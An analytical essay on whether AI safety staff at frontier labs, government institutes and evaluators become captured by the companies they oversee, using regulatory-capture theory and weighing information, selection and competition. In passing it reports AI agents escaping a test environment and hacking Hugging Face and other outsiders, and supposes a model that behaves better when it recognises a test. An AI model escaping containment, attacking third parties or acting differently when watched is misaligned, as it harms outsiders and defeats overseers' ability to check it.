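# Cognitive and financial capture of AI safety insiders

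## What capture means and who the insiders are

Regulatory capture happens when an agency that exists to oversee an industry ends up serving it. There is a related worry about AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Many people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe have gone to work inside the companies that build it, or in the government institutes and independent groups that test it, because they hope to make the technology safer from there. Some may succeed, but others may take on the outlook and interests of the places they set out to change.

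An individual is captured when something other than evidence lastingly shifts their judgment or conduct towards the interests of an institution they set out to check or change. A safety insider is someone concerned about AI risk who works at an AI company, at a government AI institute, or for an outside evaluator that depends on AI companies for access.

Suppose a researcher joins a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, because she thinks the field is moving too fast and wants to slow or at least steer it. Three years later she defends the lab's pace in public. This may be because her shares have multiplied, most of her friends now work at the lab, and she is tired of being the one who objects. It may also be because she has read test results that outsiders don't see, found that some of her fears rested on bad guesses about how the models behave, and rightly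 changed her mind. She would defend the lab the same way in either case, and probably believe what she said.

James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, saw this puzzle in American bank regulators. He told ProMarket, an online publication on economics and regulation, that the officials who loosened the rules before the 2008 financial crisis probably believed they were doing right. The banks may have argued their case well, or people in Washington may have been so dazzled by the rich and clever people from Wall Street that they mistook that impression for an argument. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of writing about the subject was telling capture apart from "plain old ideology", meaning regulators who simply acted on their own view of the world.

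### Material and cultural capture

This puzzle hardly arises in the economic theory of capture, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. The theory dates from 1971, when Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry with a lot at stake can supply both in exchange for favourable regulation. Each ordinary voter loses only a little from any one favour to an industry, so few find it worthwhile to learn about the favour, let alone fight it.

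One of Stigler's examples is the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served a single railway station, and half that if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Comparing the 48 states, Stigler found that limits for four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

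Stigler concluded that it is useless to preach to commissioners who favour the companies they regulate. Getting a different commission requires changing its political support and rewarding its members on some basis other than their services to the industry. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that his article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture", but readers have identified the article with it ever since. The kind of influence he described is now called material capture, or capture through money, jobs or other rewards. Rilinger's encyclopedia entry *Regulatory capture* (2026) lists its channels as bribery and the revolving door, the movement of staff between overseers and the firms they oversee.

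Rilinger also describes cognitive capture, which affects how regulators perceive their task and what they treat as important. The term came into wider use during the financial crisis. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, quotes the economist Willem Buiter, who used it in a paper for the central bankers' meeting at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2008. Buiter argued that the US Federal Reserve responded as it did to the growing panic on Wall Street partly because its officials had absorbed, "as if by osmosis", the financial industry's aims and its picture of reality. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, used the term slightly differently, to describe supervisors' habit of solving problems together with a bank when they should have been enforcing the rules against it.

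Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for influence that works through group identity, status and relationships, without any bargain. It can produce the same favours to industry as a bribe would. The term overlaps so much with Buiter's phrase that one of them is enough. "Cultural capture" is more useful because it points to causes that researchers can look for, whereas Buiter's phrase describes the resulting change in the official's thinking.

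Capture is hard to prove. The volume containing Kwak's chapter defines it strictly, requiring that industry repeatedly steer regulation away from the public interest by its own intent and action. Kwak doubted that he could show this even for the years before the 2008 crisis, because most of the policies had plausible arguments behind them at the time and a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. He was still very sceptical that the crisis was a freak accident. The same caution applies to AI companies. An accident after a lab releases a model would not prove that the safety staff who approved it had been captured, nor would the absence of one vindicate them.

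Capture also comes in degrees. According to Kwak, strong capture produces regulation that harms the public, while weak capture removes only part of regulation's benefit. A safety team whose judgment has softened might still leave its company safer than it would be with no team at all. Showing that an insider has been too lenient therefore does not by itself show that they should never have taken the job.

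### The insiders and their institutions

Unlike Stigler's commissioners, who held legal power over the railways and were not paid by them, lab safety staff are paid by the company they hope to restrain, and it can overrule them. The companies that matter most are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI researchers and makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, which makes Gemini. Their safety staff are meant to check their employer's decisions to train and release models. They test models for dangerous abilities, study how to make models behave as people intend, and write the policies that set which safeguards a model requires based on its capabilities.

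The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier model launches. Staff like him have no legal veto, but they can argue, object and, in the end, leave. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks this gives them real leverage. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear that staff who come to see them as villains will be hard to keep and to replace.

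Staff at government institutes look more like the officials in the older theory. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, tests advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, does similar work. Both are meant to give governments information about the technology that doesn't come from the companies selling it. Their staff are paid with public money, which removes the most direct form of material influence. But both institutes have worked largely through voluntary agreements with the companies, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

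Outside evaluators check what the companies claim about their own models. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help and whether they could cause large-scale harm. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. Such investigations depend on records and systems that only the company can open, so the evaluator needs the goodwill of the company it reports on, a position known as access dependence.

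People also move between these kinds of post. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety (Benton, 2026). Joe Carlsmith moved in the other direction, joining Anthropic after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, where he wrote about the danger that AI systems might seek power or scheme against their developers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained that he was joining the company to help design the character of its Claude models (Carlsmith, 2025). Neither move by itself indicates that a person is captured or immune to capture.

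### What a person believes, says and does

Research on regulators tends to treat captured beliefs and captured behaviour as one thing. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, found seven different descriptions of the phenomenon and ten proposed mechanisms. It replaces those descriptions with one definition, which covers social and psychological processes that bias regulators' "beliefs and behaviors" towards those of the firms they regulate. It is better to treat safety insiders' beliefs, behaviour and statements separately, because any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

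Pressure can change what insiders say without changing what they believe. Carmen Segarra, a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, concluded that Goldman Sachs had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. ProMarket describes one of her secret recordings of colleagues, in which her supervisor asks her why she has to say that there is no policy. If she had given way, the official record would have changed even if her opinion had not. The New York Fed fired her, and she sued, alleging that her finding was the reason, which the New York Fed denied.

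In AI companies, the influence on speech is usually milder and harder to interpret. Carlsmith told readers that he spoke only for himself and that he had shown his post to the communications staff of both his old and new employers before publishing it. Showing it to them was ordinary courtesy, and he was candid to mention it. But because an employer can see an insider's public writing before readers do, a change in tone may reflect that added audience more than a change in the writer's views.

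Insiders can also act in ways that don't match their beliefs. When Robinson left OpenAI, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and was not being as careful as he thought necessary. OpenAI replied, in a statement carried by The Indian Express, that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. If Robinson already held his view during some of those twelve launches, he was helping to carry out a process he thought inadequate. That doesn't necessarily count against him, since the reports might well have been worse without him. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt that he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the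 speed it was moving.

An insider may work on a launch without believing in it, or keep quiet without having been persuaded. Outsiders mostly see what insiders say and do. Direct evidence is scarcest for the claim that interests people most, that insiders have come to *believe* what suits their employer.

### Rewards, reasoning and who is left in the room

Money can change what people sincerely believe, not only what they do. Friends and colleagues can also influence a researcher's behavior without changing her mind. She might, for example, stay silent about a concern to spare a friend.

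Much of the pay at an AI company comes as shares or options, which usually vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them in stages on a set schedule. An engineer whose 4,000 shares vest evenly over four years gives up 3,000 of them by resigning in protest after one year. Leaving before the shares vest therefore costs the employee money, and the cost rises with the value of the company.

That incentive could shape a researcher's beliefs through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one has reason to want. For example, she might spend a week looking for the bug behind an alarming test result but accept a reassuring result the afternoon she gets it. She is not lying, and she doesn't feel bribed. Motivated reasoning is also hard to prove from this pattern, because if most alarming results do come from bugs, the extra week is good practice. In that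 case, her calmer view would be legitimate updating, a change of belief that her evidence justifies.

A group can also become less worried without any member changing their mind, because of who joins and who leaves. This is called a selection effect. For example, if five people on a team of ten put the chance of disaster at 40 per cent and the other five put it at 10, the average is 25. If three of the more worried people resign, the average drops to about 19.

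Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* describes two such departures in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its reported interest in putting advertising into ChatGPT. (OpenAI has said that it is exploring sustainable sources of revenue.) But resignations make the news when they come with a public letter, and we can't tell from a handful of them how the opinions of people who left compare with those of people who stayed. When a worried person leaves a lab for an evaluator, as Benton did in moving to METR, the average level of concern also changes at both organizations.

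Selection also affects who joins in the first place. Kwak notes that before 2010 hardly anyone became a bank regulator to protect consumers, because no federal agency had that as its main job, whereas people who apply to the Environmental Protection Agency probably already have strong views about the environment. People who join a lab to make AI safer are more like the EPA applicants, at least when they start.

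Some critics of the labs believe that pay, friendships and the companies' control over access and careers have captured many safety insiders. Others think most of this behaviour has other causes: insiders know more than outsiders, the most worried people decline to join or soon leave, and competition between developers limits what anyone inside can achieve, whatever they believe. A third view is that both explanations are partly right, and that their relative importance varies with the person and the job.

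## The case that safety insiders are captured

The best case that safety insiders are captured is that ordinary social pressures have changed how they judge the companies they meant to check, and that they can't easily notice the change in themselves. On this view, they joined for good reasons and still mean well, so the argument isn't an accusation of greed or dishonesty. Kwak developed the underlying theory to explain the behaviour of bank regulators.

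### Kwak's theory

One of his cases began in 1992, when Barbara Smiley, a California resident, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the lawsuit, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, a bank's interest charges had to comply only with the law of the state where it based its credit card business, and Citibank had chosen South Dakota because the rules there suited it. Twenty-five states supported Smiley at the Supreme Court, but the Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

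The regulator's position wasn't absurd, since sparing banks from fifty sets of fee rules might make credit cheaper. Under older theories, the officials were either serving their own interests or doing what they thought was right. Kwak tried to explain how they came to think it was right. He argued that people take their beliefs partly from those they identify with, look up to or know, and that an industry can use all three kinds of influence.

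Identity matters because people more readily accept a position from someone they see as part of their own group. When experimenters sort strangers into groups on trivial grounds, people give more money to members of their own group and are slower to punish them. People also like to act as they think someone of their kind would. An official who saw himself as a steward of efficient markets would have been more welcoming of the argument about cheaper credit than one who saw himself as a defender of the little guy, even if both wanted ordinary people to be better off.

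Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by the team setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visiting team. "No, I'm one of you," said the person, who actually worked for the bank's existing regulator.

People also defer to those of high status and copy them, even when the status has nothing to do with the question. In one experiment, players in a bargaining game offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Before 2008, banks had wealth, glamour and the support of famous economists, including Nobel laureates. Regulators had to decide, for example, whether banks could use statistical models of their possible losses to calculate how much capital to hold. An official who couldn't follow the mathematics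 had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and a new theory that nobody had tested in practice but that eminent people endorsed.

Kwak's last mechanism is relationships. We care what people think of us, especially if we see them often and they can see what we do. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the productivity of the cashiers directly behind her, unless their shifts rarely overlapped. The financial blogger Steve Randy Waldman went to a meeting with US Treasury officials in 2009, came away liking them more, and concluded he had been "corrupted, a little". Kwak notes that cookies were the only material benefit of a similar meeting he attended the next year.

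Banks were better placed than consumers to benefit from friendliness with regulators, though in principle it could favour either. The banks' people shared more social circles with the regulators and could afford to keep attending meetings. Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, said early in 2011 that probably more than 90 per cent of its 475 meetings over the previous five months had been with larger institutions or corporations.

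All three mechanisms work best on hard questions. When the evidence is mixed and the subject is technical, people rely on their trust in the speaker and on the speaker's credentials, which matter little when the evidence settles the question. Real uncertainty also lets an official give a friend the benefit of the doubt without embarrassment. Kwak thought cultural capture grew stronger before 2008 partly because new financial products had become so complex that officials struggled to judge them on their merits.

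Cultural and material capture can reinforce each other. An official who believes that banks harm consumers will feel uncomfortable siding with a bank. If she comes to believe that free markets are good for ordinary people, the discomfort goes away, and she can take positions that also help her future career without thinking of herself as having been bought.

Kwak did not claim that this was the main cause of deregulation. Presidents from Reagan onwards had appointed officials who already favoured it, and academic finance seemed to justify it. His experimental evidence is also indirect. It shows that group membership and status affect how people share money, whom they trust and whom they copy, but not that either changes an expert's opinion on a technical question in her own field, which is the step that matters most for AI safety researchers.

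*Cultural capture among regulators*, the review of 39 studies, groups the mechanisms in this literature under five headings, abbreviated CHAIN: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. Most of these have obvious counterparts in Kwak. His closest counterpart to avoidance is a remark by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who suggested that regulators cooperate with firms because they want "a conflict-free work life". The review, however, has no separate heading for status.

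Under the review's definition, captured regulators also marginalise alternative viewpoints. Kwak gives the example of the economist Raghuram Rajan, who warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference in 2005 that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and the Fed's policy did not change.

The review also lists 33 behavioural indicators that researchers could use to look for cultural capture. The indicators describe regulators, so researchers would have to adapt them before using them on a lab's own staff.

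### Why the theory might fit safety staff

Kwak expected cultural capture to matter most when regulators resemble the people in the industry, can identify with its social purpose, and have many social ties to it, when the industry has high status, and when the issues are technically complex and it is unclear who gains from each option. Frontier labs arguably meet these conditions more fully than Wall Street did.

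A safety researcher at a lab often has the same training as the people whose model she is testing, and she sees them every day. Outside evaluators and staff at government institutes have more distance, but many come from the same small field and deal with the same few companies. They may have worked at one of those companies or hope to work at one.

The shared mission may matter even more. Bank regulators had to be persuaded that what was good for banks was good for the public, whereas many people at AI companies believed something similar about their employer before they joined. The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press commentary published after the company's stock market listing in November 2026, describes employees who worry less about money than about what AI will do to people, although nearly all of the 5,300 staff are now millionaires. It also cites a former employee who said many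 staff think it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. Someone who thinks this way feels no conflict between her conscience and her employer's growth, whether or not the belief is true.

Status is harder to assess, because deferring to a lab's leading researchers is often sensible. They built the models and usually know more about them than anyone else. But knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone a good judge of whether the company should release it, and colleagues may defer to these researchers on both. Kwak cites a society in which people listen to great turtle hunters on public affairs, although skill at catching turtles isn't evidence of skill in politics.

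The evidence about catastrophic risk is also weak enough to leave room for capture. Fortune (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should not have been higher than the first. Experts with such inconsistent estimates have no firm measurement to rely on when their colleagues disagree with them.

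Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model behaves better when it seems to recognise that it is being tested. She has to advise on whether to delay the launch, and there is no agreed threshold for how much of this is too much. The colleague who trained the model, whom she admires, thinks the effect is an artefact of the test. A delay would spoil months of work by people she likes, and might let a company she trusts less get ahead. She decides the launch can go ahead with a note in the safety report. That might be the right decision, but every social pressure on her favoured launching, and she had no clear evidence to weigh against that pressure.

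Research on capture in AI has mostly looked at policymakers, not safety insiders. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture of American AI policy would look like and how industry might bring it about. The experts worried mainly about regulation that was missing, too weak or tilted towards some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen named agenda-setting (influence over which issues get attention) as a channel of industry influence, thirteen named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, nine the management of information, and seven cultural capture through status.

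The experts interviewed consider status a real channel of influence in AI, though not the main one. The interviews record their impressions and don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The more common answers matter for safety insiders too. Someone who works at a lab sees the problems the lab has chosen to study and the results it has chosen to circulate, so she could form an honest opinion from a lopsided sample.

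Some critics within the AI safety community worry more about the field as a whole than about individuals. The field has no formal membership and no body that settles disputes, so people in it tend to get their sense of how hard the problem is from whoever has the most prestige at the time. One such critic estimates that more than half of the field's talent works at frontier labs. If so, the labs' incentives could affect how much worry the whole field considers reasonable, including among people who have never worked for a lab. Others in the community doubt this and think a tightly coordinated group may be harder to co-opt than a scattered one.

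### What insiders say about themselves

Critics of Anthropic often start with its founding. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and many people who feared AI welcomed the new company, recommended jobs there or invested in it. Anthropic now builds some of the world's most powerful models. The critics think the safety community has been slow to object because objecting means turning against friends and admitting that its earlier advice may have been bad.

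Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research training models to use computers, later led a team that built internal research infrastructure, and left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He believes that the company was founded on a sincere premise and selects for altruistic people, and he did not accuse it of cynicism.

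He argues that the altruism itself causes the trouble. If you think your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and compromising on safety to do so becomes easier to justify. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing ahead as desirable. He was disturbed by how much it seemed to take for the company to make a decision that risked falling behind.

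According to *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the letter also says that Zarkesh described Anthropic's culture as a kind of hive mind while he worked there. He now worries, the site reports, that the company has an institutional incentive to think badly of its competitors, because its case for building frontier models depends on nobody else being fit to lead. He called his own earlier view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "far too cynical", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

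This is unusual evidence for capture, because one would expect a captured insider to worry too little, and Zarkesh thinks he worried too much, about the wrong people. But excessive distrust of rivals would serve Anthropic's interests just as well as excessive trust in Anthropic, since both make it seem important that Anthropic win.

His letter is limited evidence about safety staff because he was not one of them. His views also shifted a good deal after he left, during hundreds of conversations, some with employees of other labs. He may have been escaping one group's influence or coming under another's. Meeting people at rival companies could have made him like them more, for the same reason that Waldman came to like the Treasury officials.

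Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026, comes closer to the kind of person the theory describes. In his farewell letter, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation. But he was describing a gap between people's values and their actions, which is different from a change in their beliefs. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* also reports that he was proud of his work there and felt he had achieved what he had hoped to.

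Amodei rejects the idea that being at the frontier has made Anthropic abandon its principles. IT之家 summarises his defence as a "race to the top", in which a leading developer's safety advances eventually spread to the others. He can also point to decisions that put the company at a disadvantage, such as the delayed release of its Mythos model, which is on a list recorded in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November 2026 he said Anthropic would delay training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called this "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also asked for the government to have the power to halt development of models too powerful to contain easily.

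Lab employees have also kept speaking up. In July 2026, according to Fortune, more than 1,300 people at frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter counts against the claim that the companies have talked their staff out of worrying.

A defender of the capture theory could reply that an insider risks little by expressing general alarm when her own chief executive shares it. The Business Times reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on superintelligence within hours of Amodei's announcement. On this view, capture affects narrower judgments, such as whether her own company should delay a particular model, or whether its leaders would stop if they had to. The reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it gives up the broader claim that working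 at a lab makes people less afraid of AI.

### What capture predicts

Kwak admits that cultural capture is, if anything, harder to identify than material capture, because social influence mostly helps people accept and keep beliefs that already have respectable arguments behind them. Researchers can separate motives in a laboratory, but they can't run a regulatory agency as an experiment. Kwak still thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the theory for this reason, because rules that guard only against bribery leave regulators open to every other kind of influence.

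The capture theory makes some predictions that its rivals don't. Suppose two friends share the same worries about AI, and one joins OpenAI while the other joins Anthropic. Two years later, both read the same detailed reports of an accident at each company. If evidence alone has changed their minds, they should still roughly agree about the accidents. If the companies have captured them, each should be more forgiving of her own employer. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, because people tend to join the company they already trust, and a single survey of both companies' staff could not separate that trust from capture.

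Capture should also change people's minds most where they have the least evidence. Insiders learn a lot about how models behave in tests, which could easily justify a large change of view on that subject. They learn much less about the character of a rival's chief executive. If people who join a lab quickly become surer that its competitors can't be trusted, inside knowledge is a poor explanation.

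People's views after they leave a lab are harder to interpret. They keep the knowledge they gained there, so a justified change of view should last, while one that depended on daily contact with colleagues might fade. But Kwak also argues that cultural capture is "sticky". A regulator swayed by money would switch sides for a better offer, whereas someone who took on an idea because it came with prestige or belonging can't easily tell where she got it, so she keeps it. A captured insider might therefore keep defending a lab for years after resigning. Since the theory allows for views that fade and views that last, neither outcome supports it much.

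Anonymous surveys could separate capture from fear and competitive pressure. Employees who stay quiet to protect their jobs, or who go along with a launch because they think a rival would otherwise win, may still believe that their company is being reckless, and should be willing to say so anonymously. Captured employees would give the same reassuring answers they give in public.

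## The case that information, selection and competition explain more

Even if Kwak is right about bank regulators, capture may not explain much of what safety insiders do. They may have information that outsiders lack. The most worried people may have turned the job down or quit. Those who stayed may be as frightened as ever but work for a company that expects to fall behind its competitors if it acts on their fears.

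### What insiders can see

A lab's staff work with new models months before the public does. Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, so for four months most outsiders who argued about the state of AI were judging it by weaker systems. Staff also see the results of tests for dangerous abilities and know who has tried to misuse the models. On this account, insiders and outsiders disagree mainly because they have different evidence.

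If that is right, working at a lab should make people more worried when the evidence is worrying, and lately it seems to have done so. Axios, in a story carried by Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), reported widespread concern among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI that unreleased models were improving so fast that it might not be safe to release them or to train better ones. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote in July 2026 that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what AI systems can do.

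Evidence can also make a person less worried about one danger and more worried about another. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, thinks the risk from current models is low, but he worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It could emerge once AI systems start designing their own successors, which he says is happening faster than the company expected.

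Outsiders can rarely check such claims. Honest and captured experts alike would say "you'd agree if you had seen what I've seen". Even insiders with similar experience disagree about what it showed them. Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then, for only four months, at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

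Dario Amodei gave the fullest public defence of an insider's judgment in October 2026, in an exchange with the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, records both sides. Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine reasons for doubt. Four concerned its drive to build better AI: an in-house chip team, computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude models that now "lead" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks.

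Two more concerned Anthropic's own rules. It had dropped its promise to unilaterally slow down or stop if it couldn't show that a model was safe enough, and had added a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. The last three were a letter to Congress blaming a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law.

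Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. He defended the rule changes as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He then listed decisions from the past year that had helped safety but lost the company money or political goodwill. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law on transparency at frontier labs, when AI regulation was unpopular. Its filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise that theirs are looser. By holding back Mythos, it probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months. It had refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, and he had argued in June that the government should be able to block model releases.

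Most of these decisions did involve some sacrifice, and a company that cared only about revenue would probably have made few of them. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Amodei and Calvin each chose which decisions to list, so neither list shows how often safety concerns prevailed. A record of every time Anthropic's safety staff asked for a delay, and of what happened next, would be better evidence.

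Amodei is also an unusual test case for the theory, because he runs the company that safety staff are supposed to check. He wrote that he had learned repeatedly that Anthropic influences the rest of the industry far more when it is at the frontier. He may well have learned this from years of dealing with rivals and governments, but it is also the conclusion that most benefits his company.

### Who joins and who leaves

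Under the second explanation, selection, nobody has to change their mind. Suppose labs offer jobs to 100 researchers, half of whom put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40 per cent and half at 10 per cent. The more worried group are less likely to accept, and those who do are more likely to leave within three years.

| | Researchers who say 40% | Researchers who say 10% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
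| Offered a job | 50 | 50 | 25% |
| Accept it | 20 | 40 | 20% |
| Still there after three years | 10 | 30 | 17.5% |
| Outside the labs by then | 40 | 20 | 30% |

After three years, the average estimate is 17.5 per cent inside the labs and 30 per cent outside, although none of the 100 researchers has changed their estimate. An observer comparing the two groups might easily conclude that the labs had persuaded their staff to worry less.

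Now suppose the ten worried researchers who stayed lower their estimates from 40 per cent to 30. The average inside the labs falls to 15 per cent, 10 points below the average of everyone offered a job. Only 2.5 of those points come from people changing their minds, and they could have done so because of good evidence rather than capture. The other 7.5 come from who joined and who left.

Real careers are more complicated, because worried people also move between labs. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. If he was more worried than his average colleague at Anthropic, he raised the average level of concern there when he joined and lowered it when he resigned a few months later. Nobody knows how many people refuse lab jobs because they worry about the risks,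 since few have reason to announce it.

Selection can also make a lab's staff more worried about AI than the field is. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique of Anthropic's leadership, nonetheless describes a strong internal culture there, with views close to those of effective altruism, a movement whose members have worried about AI for years. A company known for such views will attract people who share them.

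Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, says that more senior employees of AI companies are generally more concerned about extinction. This fits badly with the simple explanation that worried people leave, because we would then expect the people who had stayed longest to be the least worried. But seniority isn't the same as length of service. Several of Anthropic's leaders founded the company because they were worried, and senior staff may also see more alarming evidence.

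Selection could make a lab's decisions just as unsafe as capture would. If the most worried members of a safety team leave, those who remain may approve a launch that the original team would have delayed, even though none of them has been captured. The remedy would differ, because changing how the company pays its staff would do little for such a team, while hiring a few more pessimists might help a lot.

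### Worried people in a company that competes

The third explanation, competition, gives individual beliefs a smaller role. A frontier lab needs enormous computing power, and to get it, the lab must persuade investors and suppliers that it will earn the money back. If it slows down alone, it risks losing customers to a rival, and the dangerous technology may arrive about as soon anyway. The lab's employees can therefore stay as worried as they ever were while the company behaves much like its competitors.

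Anthropic's finances show how strong the pressure is. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the company disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases before its stock market listing in November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts third-quarter revenue in 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, so a slow year wouldn't ruin it. But its contracts make sense only if it keeps growing, and Amodei agreed to them while calling for slower progress.

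Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's investor filing as a statement that the company will not slow its research unilaterally. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to use AI to build better AI.

Anthropic gave similar reasons for changing its safety rules. In 2023, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models, and promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. It removed that promise in February 2026. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises to act alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He called the change a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that the world is no safer if one company pauses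 while others move quickly.

Five months later, Kaplan signed the letter from lab staff calling for tools to slow AI development. His two positions are consistent, not hypocritical, if competition is what stops him from slowing down. Someone held back by competition should also support rules that bind every company, even if they cost his own company money. A captured insider might support such rules in general but object to each one that came close to passing. Anthropic's record on this is mixed, since it supported SB 53 but also circulated the draft bill that Calvin criticised.

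### From the July letter to September 2026

Kaplan signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that every company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of progress.

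The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. It had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the programmer Simon Willison was quoting a total of 1,324. Signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's head of AI safety, recruiters and sales staff. Anthropic's group was the largest, but it equalled only about a tenth of the staff the company had by November.

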